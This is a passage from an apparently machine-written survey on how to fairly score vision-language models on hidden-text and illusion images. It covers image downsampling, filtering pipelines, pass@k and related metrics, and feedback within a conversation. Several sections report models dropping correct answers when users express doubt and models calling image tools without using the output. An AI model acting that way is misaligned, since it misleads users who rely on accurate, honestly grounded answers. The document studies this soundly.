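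Shrinking a picture also reduces the number of patches a model has to process, which might help it. Peng and colleagues tried to separate this effect from the loss of fine detail using SquintBench, a set of 1,076 hidden-text pictures from a real content-moderation system. They scored each transcription from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched the right text. People scored 98.6. The small open model Qwen3.5-9B scored 26.4 on the original pictures and 39.3 on blurred ones with the same number of patches. With only 64 patches it scored 29.2, but stronger blurring at 64 patches raised this to 67.0. Removing fine detail therefore accounts for much of the benefit. Having fewer patches may also help, but the experiment can't fully separate the two effects because making a picture smaller also removes detail.

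Changing the contrast helped much less, because it makes light areas lighter and dark areas darker in the bricks as well as in the hidden letter. Liu and colleagues found the same when they tried 27 image operations on their most weakly hidden outlines. Six operations that adjusted brightness or contrast without blurring gave accuracies between 1.33% and 2%, close to the 1.1% for unprocessed pictures, while the best blur reached 15%.

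A shrunken copy contains no information that the original lacks. Peng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the image encoder's output for full-size pictures. The classifiers detected hidden text almost perfectly but were much worse at identifying the characters. The encoder's output evidently retains some trace of the hidden text, and shrinking the picture makes that trace easier for the model to use.

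### Near-perfect scores on HC-Bench

Li and colleagues shrank the HC-Bench pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels, keeping their proportions. The 11 models had recognised almost nothing in the full-size pictures, but with the shrunken ones they scored between 91.07% and 100% on both hidden text and hidden objects. Even LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a small model that was already old at the time, recognised 91.07% of the text and 98.21% of the objects.

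Li and colleagues found this range of sizes by testing five models on one picture, which hid the words "New York". All five read it at 32 to 128 pixels, and none could at larger sizes. Darkening the picture and raising its contrast failed with every model at all three settings. One picture is weak evidence that such changes never work, but the larger tests described above support the same conclusion.

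### Lower scores on FreqBlind

Liu and colleagues got much lower scores in September 2026 when they tested shrinking on FreqBlind, their set of 6,000 pictures. Half of the pictures hide outlines of animals or objects. The other half hide four-letter strings, split equally between real and invented words. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to name the hidden content after one of three kinds of processing.

The first method shrank each picture to a width of 40 pixels. The second was SMSP, the method by Tu and colleagues that produced the filtered copies in the opening comparison. SMSP makes three copies of the picture and removes a different amount of fine detail from each. It then shrinks each copy, places it on a white background and sends all three to the model with the original. It needs several copies because the best amount of filtering depends on the size of the hidden content. In tests by Tu and colleagues,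 the most filtered copy, sent with the original, gave 76.1% accuracy on large characters and 47.0% on small ones. The least filtered copy gave 15.1% on large characters and 88.0% on small ones.

The third method, ControlTrace, uses a small neural network to reconstruct the control image, the plain drawing that ControlNet worked into the scene. Liu and colleagues trained the network on pairs of generated scenes and their drawings. In the test, the network received only the scene, and the multimodal model then tried to name what the reconstructed drawing showed.

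| Method | Outlines, all strengths | Outlines, weakest | Outlines, strongest | Words, all strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed picture | 6.30% | 1.1% | 12.3% | 2.57% |
| Shrinking | 19.43% | 2.8% | 37.4% | 53.60% |
| SMSP | 33.33% | 12.7% | 47.2% | 63.37% |
| ControlTrace | 60.21% | 45.4% | 69.6% | 61.62% |

ControlTrace did best on outlines, particularly weakly hidden ones, but on words its score was too close to SMSP's to tell which was better. Even a perfect reconstruction would not have scored 100%, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B named only 78% of the outlines and 80% of the words in a sample of the original drawings.

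ControlTrace also depends on how the pictures were made, because the network learned to undo one particular way of hiding a shape. Its training pictures came from the same version of ControlNet as FreqBlind, though with different scenes and drawings. On outlines hidden with another version of ControlNet, its accuracy fell to 4.78%, compared with 22.56% for SMSP.

### Why the two results for shrinking differ

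The strength of the hidden shapes doesn't explain the gap between the two tests. FreqBlind uses strengths of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, but Liu and colleagues also made 3,000 outline pictures within HC-Bench's range, at 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. Shrinking these pictures gave accuracies of only 9.4%, 13.3% and 18.2%.

The pictures don't fully explain it either, because three other groups have tried shrinking on HC-Bench and none came near the original scores. One group, Chen and Soydaner (2026), found in *Now You See the Hate* that shrinking made a very small model do worse, perhaps because too little of the picture was left for its encoder. Liu and colleagues used the 84 pictures that hide objects or Latin text, so their row combines their separate results for the two types.

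| Test and model | Size after shrinking | Full-size pictures | Shrunken pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 11 models | 32 to 128 pixels | 0–5.4% | 91–100% |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40 pixels wide | 3.6% | 31.0% |
| Peng and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | one eighth | 5.4% | 33.9% |
| Peng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | one eighth | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Peng and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | one eighth | 1.8% | 12.5% |
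| Chen and Soydaner, Qwen2-VL-2B | 64 pixels, longer side | 17.0% | 2.7% |

A weaker model probably does not explain Liu and colleagues' result. Li and colleagues reported 100% on text for Qwen2-VL-7B, the predecessor of the model Liu and colleagues used. The newer model read at most 57.1% of the Latin text at any of five sizes, even with Li and colleagues' question.

Scoring probably explains some of the difference on objects, because Liu and colleagues used an automatic rule that required the target's name rather than accepting a general category. On text, though, their rule was looser than the original exact match because it accepted any answer containing the right word, so it should have raised scores rather than lowered them.

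Two features of the original procedure might have raised its scores. Li and colleagues specify a range of sizes rather than one fixed size. If they tried several sizes and kept the best result, the model had more than one chance at each picture. They also don't say whether they left out the follow-up question naming the answer when they tested shrunken pictures. Neither possibility is confirmed, but either would make the test easier than asking one direct question about a picture of fixed size.

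Shrinking the pictures can clearly help, since accuracy rose in every row of the table except the last. The near-perfect scores are much less well established, and the benefit varies widely between models. On SquintBench, reducing the pictures to 40 by 40 pixels raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 18.15 to 44.91 but lowered Claude Opus 5's from 22.26 to 11.07. GPT-6 Astra scored 8.33 on the originals and 6.26 on the shrunken pictures. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) found in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* that GPT-6 Astra read ordinary text in images about as well as people (98.1% against 98.0%), so it has no general difficulty with reading.

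### Who gets the credit

Suppose a tester who can already see a hidden word tries several blurs and sends the model the one in which the letters are clearest. The model then only has to read large letters, which most models do well. The tester's choice of blur passes some knowledge of the word to the model, so the picture counts as a hint even if the prompt contains none.

A fixed pipeline that processes every picture the same way doesn't depend on anyone having seen the answer, but its score measures the whole system rather than the model alone. On FreqBlind, Qwen2.5-VL-7B named 6.30% of the outlines by itself and 60.21% with ControlTrace. The first figure describes the model, but the operator of an image filter should care about the second.

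Training can build some of this ability into the model. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to read hidden text with guidance from a frozen copy of itself that also received a shrunken version of each picture. After training, the model's score on SquintBench rose from 26.50 to 88.61, and its accuracy on HC-Bench rose from 1.8% to 44.6%. The trained model received only the original pictures in these tests, so its answers can be credited to the model itself.

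A model that decides by itself to blur a picture also deserves credit, much as a person does for squinting. People need this kind of adjustment too. In the study by Tu and colleagues, participants' accuracy fell from about 99% to 60% when each picture appeared for only one second. o3-pro therefore deserves some credit for processing the Mona Lisa picture with its own tools, although the prompt had encouraged it to look closely or squint.

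A model deserves less credit for using a tool if the prompt recommended it. In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, Wang and Wang (2026) gave models from Google's Gemini Flash family tools for drawing lines, cropping, sampling colours and blurring. They instructed the models to sort each question into a category, such as hidden content, and recommended a sequence of tools for each category. If a model then blurred a picture, the idea came mostly from Wang and Wang. The models rarely used the blur tool, and Wang and Wang report no separate accuracy for hidden-content questions.

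A model can call the right tool and still not use the result. In one type of question, the model drew a straight reference line beside a line that might be curved and then enlarged the area. It often answered that the line was straight even when the enlarged picture clearly showed a curve. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) found a similar problem across six models and five benchmarks, with models often calling image tools without using the output. A tester can check for this by secretly replacing a tool's output with one from a different picture. If the model's answer stays the same, it probably didn't come from the tool.

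Peng and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro pictures that were already shrunk, so the results don't show how well these models would choose their own tools. But GPT-6 Astra got only 12.5% of HC-Bench right at each of the two reduced sizes, so choosing to shrink the pictures to those sizes would not have been enough. Other tools might help more. Rasheed and colleagues found that, across 34 visual abilities, specialist tools closed some performance gaps but not others.

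### Keeping the help fair

A fair test applies the same processing to every picture, including pictures that hide nothing. If only the pictures with hidden content are blurred, the blur itself reveals that there is something to find. *Illusory VQA* (Rostamkhani, Ansari and colleagues, 2024) used one fixed filter and included pictures with no illusion. Such pictures also show whether the processing causes false alarms, as shrinking did with ordinary photographs in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

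The tester also has to choose the settings without using the answers to the test pictures. Tu and colleagues chose the filter settings for SMSP on a small separate set of pictures. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that, for both their fixed operations and ControlTrace, they compared settings on the same pictures they used for the final scores. This probably made the best settings look somewhat better than they would on new pictures.

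The processing can still vary from picture to picture if the choice depends only on the picture. Chen and Soydaner trained a system to decide how much weight to give each of seven processed views when looking for hidden hateful messages. On messages it had not seen in training, its accuracies on hateful and harmless pictures averaged 93.2%, compared with 89.1% when all views had equal weight. Their score of 98.2% on HC-Bench is a different kind of result, because they counted a picture as solved if any view led to the right answer.

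The wording of the prompt should stay the same when a tester compares processed and unprocessed pictures. Liu and colleagues tried SMSP on the Latin text in HC-Bench with two questions. The model read 10.7% of the text when asked whether the picture contained any hidden text, and 42.9% when told that there was a hidden word and asked for it. A tester who had introduced the second question together with the processing would have credited the processing with an improvement that came from the prompt.

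The system should also receive the original picture along with the processed copies if it has to answer ordinary questions. On SimpleVQA, a test of factual questions about pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell only from 47.5% to 46.5% when SMSP included the original, but it fell to 5.0% when the model received only the filtered copies.

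## Several independent attempts: what "right at least once" and "right every time" measure

Chen and Soydaner counted a picture as solved if any of seven processed views led to the right answer, which gave the model seven chances at each picture. Extra chances raise a score even if the model sees no better on any of them. A score from several tries therefore means little unless the tester also reports the number of tries and how many had to succeed.

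The most lenient rule is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* independent trials is right. The strictest is all-of-k, the probability that all *k* are right. If a model has the same chance *p* of being right on every trial, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

all-of-k = *p*ᵏ

If a model guesses at random among five options, *p* is 20%. The chance of three wrong answers in a row is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%, so the model is right at least once in three tries 48.8% of the time. It is right all three times only 0.8% of the time.

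These formulas apply only when each attempt is a fresh conversation, because a model that has been told its last answer was wrong has a different chance of success. The model's word choice must also involve some randomness, which testers control with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so extra tries make little difference.

### Estimating both measures from a record of attempts

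In practice, the tester doesn't know *p* and has only a record of *n* attempts at a question, of which *c* were right. The usual estimate comes from research on AI-written computer code:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* attempts out of *n*, and the fraction is the share of those picks that contain only wrong answers. Suppose a model answers a question five times and is right once. There are 10 ways to pick three of the five attempts, and four of them leave out the right answer. The estimate of pass@3 is therefore 1 − 4/10, or 60%.

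A tester might instead put the observed success rate of 20% into the first formula, which gives 49%, but this shortcut is too low on average. If the true chance is 20%, then over many repeats of the five-attempt experiment the shortcut averages 41.5%, while the estimator averages 48.8%, the correct value.

The matching estimate for all-of-k is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). In the example it is zero, because no set of three attempts contains three right answers. For a whole test, the tester averages the estimates for each question.

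The next table shows how a blind guesser would score if it picked at random each time and all answers were equally likely.

| What the guesser picks from | One try | At least once in 3 | At least once in 8 | At least once in 32 | Every time in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 nouns | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 3.2% | under 0.001% |
| 90 two-digit numbers | 1.1% | 3.3% | 8.6% | 30.1% | under 0.001% |
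| 20 animals | 5% | 14.3% | 33.7% | 80.6% | 0.01% |
| Five options | 20% | 48.8% | 83.2% | 99.9% | 0.8% |
| Yes or no | 50% | 87.5% | 99.6% | 100% | 12.5% |

With 32 tries, the guesser finds the number on almost a third of two-digit dot plates. A real model probably repeats a few guesses, which makes it less likely than the guesser to be right at least once and more likely to be right every time.

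### How successes are spread across the pictures

Models with the same single-try score can differ greatly on the other two measures. All three models below are right 20% of the time on average.

| Chance of success | At least once in 3 | Every time in 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% on every picture | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| 40% on half the pictures, zero on the rest | 39.2% | 3.2% |
| 100% on a fifth of the pictures, zero on the rest | 20% | 20% |

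The first model has the same modest chance of being right on every picture, while the third gets the same pictures right every time. Reporting both measures lets a reader tell these cases apart.

### A no-image run with three attempts

The no-image run in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a benchmark from October 2026, shows what this kind of analysis can reveal about guessing. The benchmark's 522 open questions, based on 288 images and 234 videos, are about things that a scene implies without showing directly. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion on a list written for that question. People scored 93.1%, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 53.6% over three attempts per question. Scale Labs' leaderboard lists Gemini 4 Argon slightly higher, at 55.4%, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

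GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6% without the images and videos, with 2.4% on the image questions and 11.7% on the video questions. It answered 67 of the 522 questions correctly at least once in three attempts, but only four correctly all three times.

The paper attributes these successes to guessing, mainly on questions with two possible answers. One question asked whether a person in a rowboat had passed in front of another boat or behind it. The model correctly answered "behind" on its first attempt but answered differently on the other two. Another asked which side of a player a puck had passed on. The model was right on its first attempt without the video, but wrong on all three attempts with it.

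The published figures imply that the model got about 35 questions right once, 28 twice and 4 three times. The table tests how well guessing explains these counts by comparing them with the counts expected under three simple assumptions about luck. This calculation isn't in the paper.

| | Equal luck on all 522 | 92 guessable questions, 35% chance each | 86 guessable questions, 40% chance each | Actual result |
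|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 6.6% | 6.2% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Right at least once | 97 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Right exactly twice | 6 | 22 | 25 | about 28 |
| Right every time | 0.15 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 4 |

The results fit much better if the model had a reasonable chance on about one question in six and almost none on the rest than if it had the same chance on every question. An equal chance predicts too many questions with at least one right answer and too few with two or three. The real chances must have varied more than this simple split, and other combinations would fit too. The four questions that the model got right every time need no special explanation, since with those chances luck alone would produce about that many.

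A chance of 35% or 40% is lower than a coin toss would give on two-way questions. The prompt may be responsible, because it told the model not to guess if it lacked the information to answer. Experiments by Asadi and colleagues showed that the wording of a no-image control can change the guess rate considerably. The 6.6% may therefore underestimate how often the model could guess right.

The guess rate also depends on the scoring rule. The 67 questions with at least one right answer make up 12.8% of the test, and the four with three right answers make up 0.8%. If a tester gives a model three tries with the pictures and requires only one right answer, the fair comparison is the 12.8% guess rate. Subtracting the single-try rate of 6.6% would leave some of the luck in the score.

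### Thirty-two tries on the Turing Eye Test

The Turing Eye Test, the benchmark introduced in *Pixels, Patterns, but no Poetry*, allows many more attempts. It includes 150 scenes with hidden text and 150 coloured-dot plates, which have extra dots in colours close to those of the hidden character. The published results cover models released up to August 2025. These are the scores of five of them:

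| Model | Dot plates, 1 try | Dot plates, 32 tries | Hidden text, 1 try | Hidden text, 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.33% | 16% | 0% | 0.67% |
| Grok-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.33% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0% | 1.33% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No model on the *Pixels, Patterns, but no Poetry* project page read any hidden text on a single try. With 32 tries, GPT-5 read one of the 150 pictures and Grok-4 read two. Results were mostly flat like this, and the paper concludes that the models lack the necessary perception and that trying more answers can't make up for it. Most models ran at a temperature of 0.3, which allows little variation. A higher setting might have produced a few more right answers, but some of those would have been lucky guesses.

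GPT-5 read five of the 150 dot plates with one try and 24 with 32 tries. If its chance had been 3.33% on every plate, it would have read about 99 with 32 tries. The single-try score is uncertain because it rests on five successes, but even a 1% chance on every plate would have given more than 40. GPT-5's successes must therefore have been concentrated on a minority of plates.

This pattern has at least two possible explanations. GPT-5 may have dimly made out the characters on the easier plates, or it may have kept making the same few guesses, which happened to be right for some plates and wrong for the others. Running the no-image control 32 times would help distinguish these explanations, because repeated guesses of the second kind would probably recur without the picture.

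A training experiment in the same paper shows how little a 32-try score may reveal about perception. The researchers trained different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on pictures of the same kind:

| Part trained | Dot plates, 1 try | Dot plates, 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.3% |
| Language model only | 0.67% | 14% |
| Image encoder only | 87.33% | 98.67% |

Training only the language model leaves the image encoder's output unchanged, but it can teach the model which answers are common on such plates. After this training, the model's 32-try score was within two points of GPT-5's, but it still read only one plate in 150 on a single try. Better guessing would explain this, though the language model might also have learned to use weak traces of the character in the encoder's output. After the image encoder was trained, however, the model read most plates on the first try.

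Worked examples had a similar but smaller effect. Three examples in the prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's 32-try score on the dot plates from zero to 4%, but its single-try score stayed at zero. A hint can therefore raise pass@k without visibly improving the answer a user would normally get.

### Any of seven views, or one answer by vote

Several attempts can also use different versions of the same picture. In their ControlTrace study, Liu and colleagues tested this with seven views designed by Chen and Soydaner: the original picture, one with enhanced contrast, one with emphasised edges, three that separate figure from background in different ways, and one that keeps only the coarse shapes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered a question about each view separately, and the researchers scored the seven answers in two ways.

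| Hidden content | One answer chosen by vote | Any of the seven answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines, all strengths | 19.37% | 45.10% |
| Outlines, weakest | 2.9% | 19.2% |
| Outlines, strongest | 36.7% | 66.5% |
| Words, all strengths | 23.03% | 43.00% |

Luck can't account for most of the 45.10%. There are 50 equally common targets, so a model that gave the same seven names for every picture could be right on at most 14% of them. It would reach 14% only if all seven names were on the list of targets, and the model never saw that list. In many pictures, at least one view must have made the hidden shape easier to recognise.

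The vote does much worse because a shape that is clear in only one view can lose to wrong answers from the other six. The any-view score avoids this problem by using the answer key to find the successful view, which a content filter can't do. Liu and colleagues therefore report it separately from accuracy, as a diagnostic. The gap between the any-view and vote scores shows how much a system might gain from choosing better among its answers.

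### The case for pass@k, and the problem of guessing

A single-try score can hide an ability that appears only sometimes. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, uses pass@k to test whether any of the answers a model is likely to produce contains a correct line of reasoning. Similarly, an image model that reads a faint word one time in ten scores 10% on a single try, but has about a 97% chance of reading it at least once in 32 tries. A developer could conclude that the necessary information reaches the answer at least occasionally, so further training might make the model more reliable.

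Pass@k is also a practical measure when answers are easy to check. A programmer can run ten versions of a program and keep the one that passes the tests. A person looking for a hidden word may be able to check a suggested answer by looking at the image again, but an automatic filter can't check answers this way.

Pass@k also rewards guessing, especially when there are few possible answers, so researchers often remove multiple-choice questions before using it. *ProxyThinker* (2025) removed them from a visual mathematics test, which left 114 problems. *INFUSER* (2026) excludes purely multiple-choice tests because a model can raise its score just by trying many of the options.

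*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values of *k* between 2 and 32, since larger values give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by accident. Even this range allows too many attempts for many illusion tests. Someone guessing blindly among 20 animals would have a 34% chance of being right at least once in eight tries (see the table of blind guesses).

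Open-answer questions reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, looked for lucky guesses in competition mathematics, where a model has to supply the number itself. They cut off a model's written solution at different points, had the model finish it 128 times from each point, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. In a normal successful solution, this rate should rise as the model makes progress. In some solutions it stayed close to zero until just before the answer and then jumped, which suggested that the model had guessed.

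Such late jumps occurred in 20% of the correct solutions by Qwen2.5-1.5B, 14% of those by the larger Qwen2.5-7B, and none of those by Qwen3-32B, a model trained for reasoning. When the researchers excluded the suspected guesses on another set of problems, the pass@k scores of the two Qwen2.5 models fell markedly. All these models are small or old by current standards, so the percentages don't apply to today's best models. The method also requires judging the written reasoning, not just the answer, which has its own difficulties.

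For hidden-content images, pass@k is most useful when many answers are possible and the tester also reports how the model scores without the image, given the same number of tries. Even then, a high score shows only that the model can sometimes find the answer, and a user who asks once gets the single-try performance.

### Requiring most or all attempts to succeed

All-of-k removes most lucky guesses, but it can be too strict. A model that reads each picture correctly 95% of the time gets all of three trials right 86% of the time, but all of 16 trials right only 44% of the time. As *k* grows, even a very reliable model's score falls towards zero unless the model never makes a mistake.

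Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, proposed a measure that covers the range between the two extremes. Their G-Pass@k gives the probability that at least a chosen share τ (tau) of *k* attempts is right. From a record of *n* attempts with *c* right answers, the estimate is

G-Pass@k(τ) = Σ C(*c*, *j*) × C(*n* − *c*, *k* − *j*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where the sum runs over every number of right answers *j* from τ × *k*, rounded up, to *k*. When τ is close to zero, one right answer is enough and the result is pass@k. When τ is 1, the result is all-of-k.

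Suppose a model is right in three of five attempts, and *k* is 3. Every pick of three attempts includes at least one right answer, so pass@3 is 100%. Seven of the ten possible picks include at least two right answers, so requiring two out of three gives 70%. Only one pick contains three right answers, so the all-of-3 score is 10%.

The researchers tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on mathematics problems, with 48 attempts per problem and *k* set to 16. On their main test, GPT-4o scored 44.8% when it answered once, choosing the most probable word at each step, and 22.2% when all 16 attempts had to be right. DeepSeek R1, the best model on that test, scored 81.1% and 69.5%. On a small set of competition problems, OpenAI's o1-mini fell from 60.3% to 15.6%.

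DeepSeek R1's failures were concentrated on a minority of the problems. If it had an 81.1% chance of solving each problem, it would have been right in all 16 attempts only 3.5% of the time. Its actual score was 69.5%, so it solved most of the problems almost every time. A single average would hide this difference between problems, as it would for a model that always recognises large hidden letters but never small ones.

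### When the same answer comes back every time

All-of-k exposes lucky guesses, but not stable shortcuts such as a remembered solution or a fixed preference for one answer.

*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026) gives a clear example with a chart that eye doctors use for people who can't read letters. It shows a capital E in different sizes, turned to face right, left, up or down, and the viewer must name the direction. Four of the charts contained 61 Es that all faced the same way. The researchers tested the chat apps of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini but did not record the exact version for every session.

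In the apps' fast mode, the models reported the same direction for every E on such a chart in 96% to 100% of trials. Across all the E charts, however, their accuracy ranged from 43.0% for Gemini to 97.0% for GPT. Agreement within one reply is weaker evidence than agreement between separate conversations, because the model's earlier answers are part of the input for its later ones. But many errors also recurred when the researchers changed the prompt or when another person ran the test.

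Most of Gemini's mistakes in fast mode were to answer "right", the direction a printed E normally faces. It read the right-facing chart almost perfectly, but got only 11.0% of the left-facing Es, 1.4% of the down-facing ones and none of the up-facing ones. On a test that used only normal letters, Gemini would have looked both accurate and consistent.

Comparing several models can expose an error that one model repeats, if the others don't share it. In the study by Wasif and colleagues, agreement with the majority answer tracked accuracy almost perfectly, because most readings of most charts were correct. Agreement won't track accuracy that way for pictures that most models misread. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, when at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of those models failed for the same kind of reason.

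Even in fresh conversations, repeated trials share whatever the app does to the picture or adds to the prompt. In fast mode, the Claude app read none of the up-facing Es correctly, whereas Claude read all of them in an earlier test that used its programming interface directly. It is unclear from this comparison which difference between the app and the interface mattered. With extended reasoning, the app's accuracy on the up-facing chart rose to 35.1%, but its answers varied more from one tester to another.

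The fast mode of the Claude app also shows how all-of-k can give a perfect score to a model that can't tell two pictures apart. It read the down-facing Es correctly 100% of the time, but it usually read the up-facing Es as facing down too, and it gave the same direction with both prompts and for every tester. Its perfect record on the down-facing chart was therefore no evidence that it could tell down from up, and a rule that required both charts to be right would have given it zero. It wasn't ignoring the picture altogether, since it read 99.5% of the left-facing Es correctly.

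## Trying again in the same conversation: how feedback helps a model reach the answer

Independent trials all start from the same point, but in a sequential attempt the conversation contains the model's earlier answers and the tester's reactions to them. These can lead the model to the right answer even if it sees no more in the picture than it did at first.

Suppose a model says that a hidden portrait shows Einstein, and the tester replies, "No, try again." The model can now rule out Einstein. The reply also suggests that the tester knows the answer, so the tester's next reaction will be informative too. Finally, the reply implies that a better answer exists, which rules out "nothing is hidden here". This may be the most useful clue for hidden-content images, because models often deny that there is anything to find.

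### What crossing off wrong answers is worth

If a model guesses among equally likely candidates and never repeats a rejected answer, its chance of being right within three tries is three divided by the number of candidates. If each try is in a fresh conversation, the model may repeat a wrong guess, so its chance is lower. With ten candidates, the chance is 30% in the same conversation and 27.1% (1 − 0.9³) in fresh ones.

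| Candidates | One try | Three fresh trials | Three tries with elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 5% | 14.3% | 15% |
| 10 | 10% | 27.1% | 30% |
| 4 | 25% | 57.8% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 87.5% | 100% |

Narrowing the list helps much more than elimination here. With ten candidates, elimination adds only 2.9 percentage points, while a hint that cuts the list to four adds 30.7 points even in fresh trials. The hint multiplies the chance of success by 2.13, and elimination from the shorter list multiplies it by a further 1.30, raising it from 27.1% to 75% overall.

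Elimination helps far more when the model usually gives the same wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer is the Mona Lisa, and the model answers Einstein 80% of the time, the Mona Lisa 15% and Napoleon 5%. In two fresh trials, it has only a 28% chance of naming the Mona Lisa at least once. If the tester rejects a wrong first answer and the model chooses between the other two in the same proportions as before, the chance rises to about 76%.

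Some models do work through the options like this. In *InterFeedback*, Zhao, Pei and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1 the same visual puzzle twice, with the same feedback after each wrong answer. In one run it answered D, C and then B, which was right. In the other it answered A, C, D and finally B, having tried every option.

Other models don't use the feedback. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on mathematics problems with one attempt each, then let it try again after wrong answers. In about 70% of cases where it failed five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer every time. Training with "try again" messages improved its accuracy over several turns by up to 14%. A model's score after feedback therefore depends partly on whether it has learned to change its answer.

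### Stopping at the first right answer

If a tester stops as soon as the model answers correctly, every conversation that reaches the right answer looks like a success. With four options and four tries, even a model that guesses blindly will always succeed if it never repeats an answer. Stopping also keeps the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, which it might have done if asked again.

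Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, measured how much this rule can raise scores. They asked two text models to review their answers to five-option common-sense questions for up to two rounds. In one version, they used the answer key to stop once the model was right. In another, the model reviewed every answer. They also calculated how well random guessing would do if it started from the model's first answers and stopped once it matched the answer key.

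| Model | First answer | Reviews until right | Random guesses until right | Reviews of every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.8% | 89.7% | 87.9% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 82.0% | 85.5% | 91.0% | 80.0% |

The random guesser picks from the four remaining options and then, if necessary, from the last three. It corrects a quarter of the errors in the first round and a third of the rest in the second, or half in total. GPT-3.5 barely beat this, and GPT-4 did worse. Without the answer key, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 34 points. The calculation for random guessing applies to any model, though these two are long out of date.

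The same problem affects visual tasks. Tripathy and Krishnan (2026), in *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, trained the small model Qwen3-VL-4B to draw a box around a described object, look at the result and redraw the box twice. Accuracy was 82.0% when they kept whichever of the three boxes best matched the true location, but 64.0% when they kept the last one. The original model, which drew a single box, scored 79.6%.

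Tripathy and Krishnan then tried several ways of choosing a box without knowing the true location, such as stopping when the box hardly moved or keeping the one the model was most confident in. All of them did worse than keeping the first box. After further training, redrawing did less harm, but the first box was still the best choice. They recommend reporting three scores: the score for the first answer, the best score a rule can reach without the answer key, and the score when the answer key is used to choose. For illusion images, the gap between the last two would show how much of an apparent improvement came from the tester's knowledge.

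### Questioning only the wrong answers

Feedback is uneven when a tester questions only wrong answers and accepts right ones without comment. People do this naturally in conversation, and a test can also be designed this way. On HC-Bench, for example, Li and colleagues sent their follow-up question only when the model had failed the direct question. A model can learn from uneven feedback that any doubt means its answer was wrong, and it is never prompted to change a right answer.

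Data from *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026), a text-only study, can be used to estimate how much doubt alone changes a model's answers. Qwen2.5-7B first answered 200 trivia questions, getting 119 right and 81 wrong. When the user then said that the answer was wrong, without suggesting another, the model corrected 12 of its errors but abandoned 71 of its right answers.

Accuracy fell from 59.5% to 30% because Tran challenged every answer. If Tran had challenged only the wrong answers, the model would have kept all 119 right ones and corrected 12 others, for an accuracy of 65.5%. Feedback would then have seemed to help, even with the same model and the same message.

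Multimodal models also give up right answers when the picture hasn't changed. *PRISM-VLM* (Park and Kim, 2026) tested 42 small or low-cost models on questions from 15 visual benchmarks. After each right answer, the model received up to three messages: first a mild request to reconsider, then an expression of doubt, then a plausible wrong answer. On average, the models changed 20% of their right answers after the mild request. They kept only 64.3% through the first two messages, and only in those cases did they see the wrong suggestion.

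Accuracy was a poor predictor of how often a model kept its correct answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 66.8% of the original questions correctly but kept 7.8% of those answers through all three messages. Qwen3-VL-2B answered 61.1% correctly and kept 89.0% of those answers. Because Park and Kim scored only answers that were right at first, their results don't show how many errors the same messages would have corrected.

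Stronger denials can also have large effects on more capable models. In Zhu's *Benchmarking Gaslighting Negation Attacks Against Reasoning Models* (2025), o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost an average of 25.6 to 28.8 points across three visual benchmarks when the user denied their answers.

Having already answered a question can make a model either more or less likely to adopt a wrong suggestion. In tests by Islam and colleagues, Grok 4.2 adopted 36.9% of wrong suggestions that arrived with the question but only 10.8% of those that arrived after it had answered. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 40.1% to 51.2%. The effect of a second message on one model is therefore weak evidence of its effect on another.

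A model that readily changes its answers will correct more of its errors. Rabby (2026), in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, tested 13 models on moral situations in pictures and found that the models that corrected more wrong answers after the user disagreed also abandoned more right ones. A high correction rate could therefore come from readiness to change answers, without any improvement in how the model interprets the picture. To distinguish between these explanations, the tester has to question right answers as well.

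### "Close, but a more famous person"

Partial feedback gives a model more information than a plain "no". For example, the reply "Close, but a more famous person" confirms that the picture shows a person and rules out everyone less famous than the last guess.

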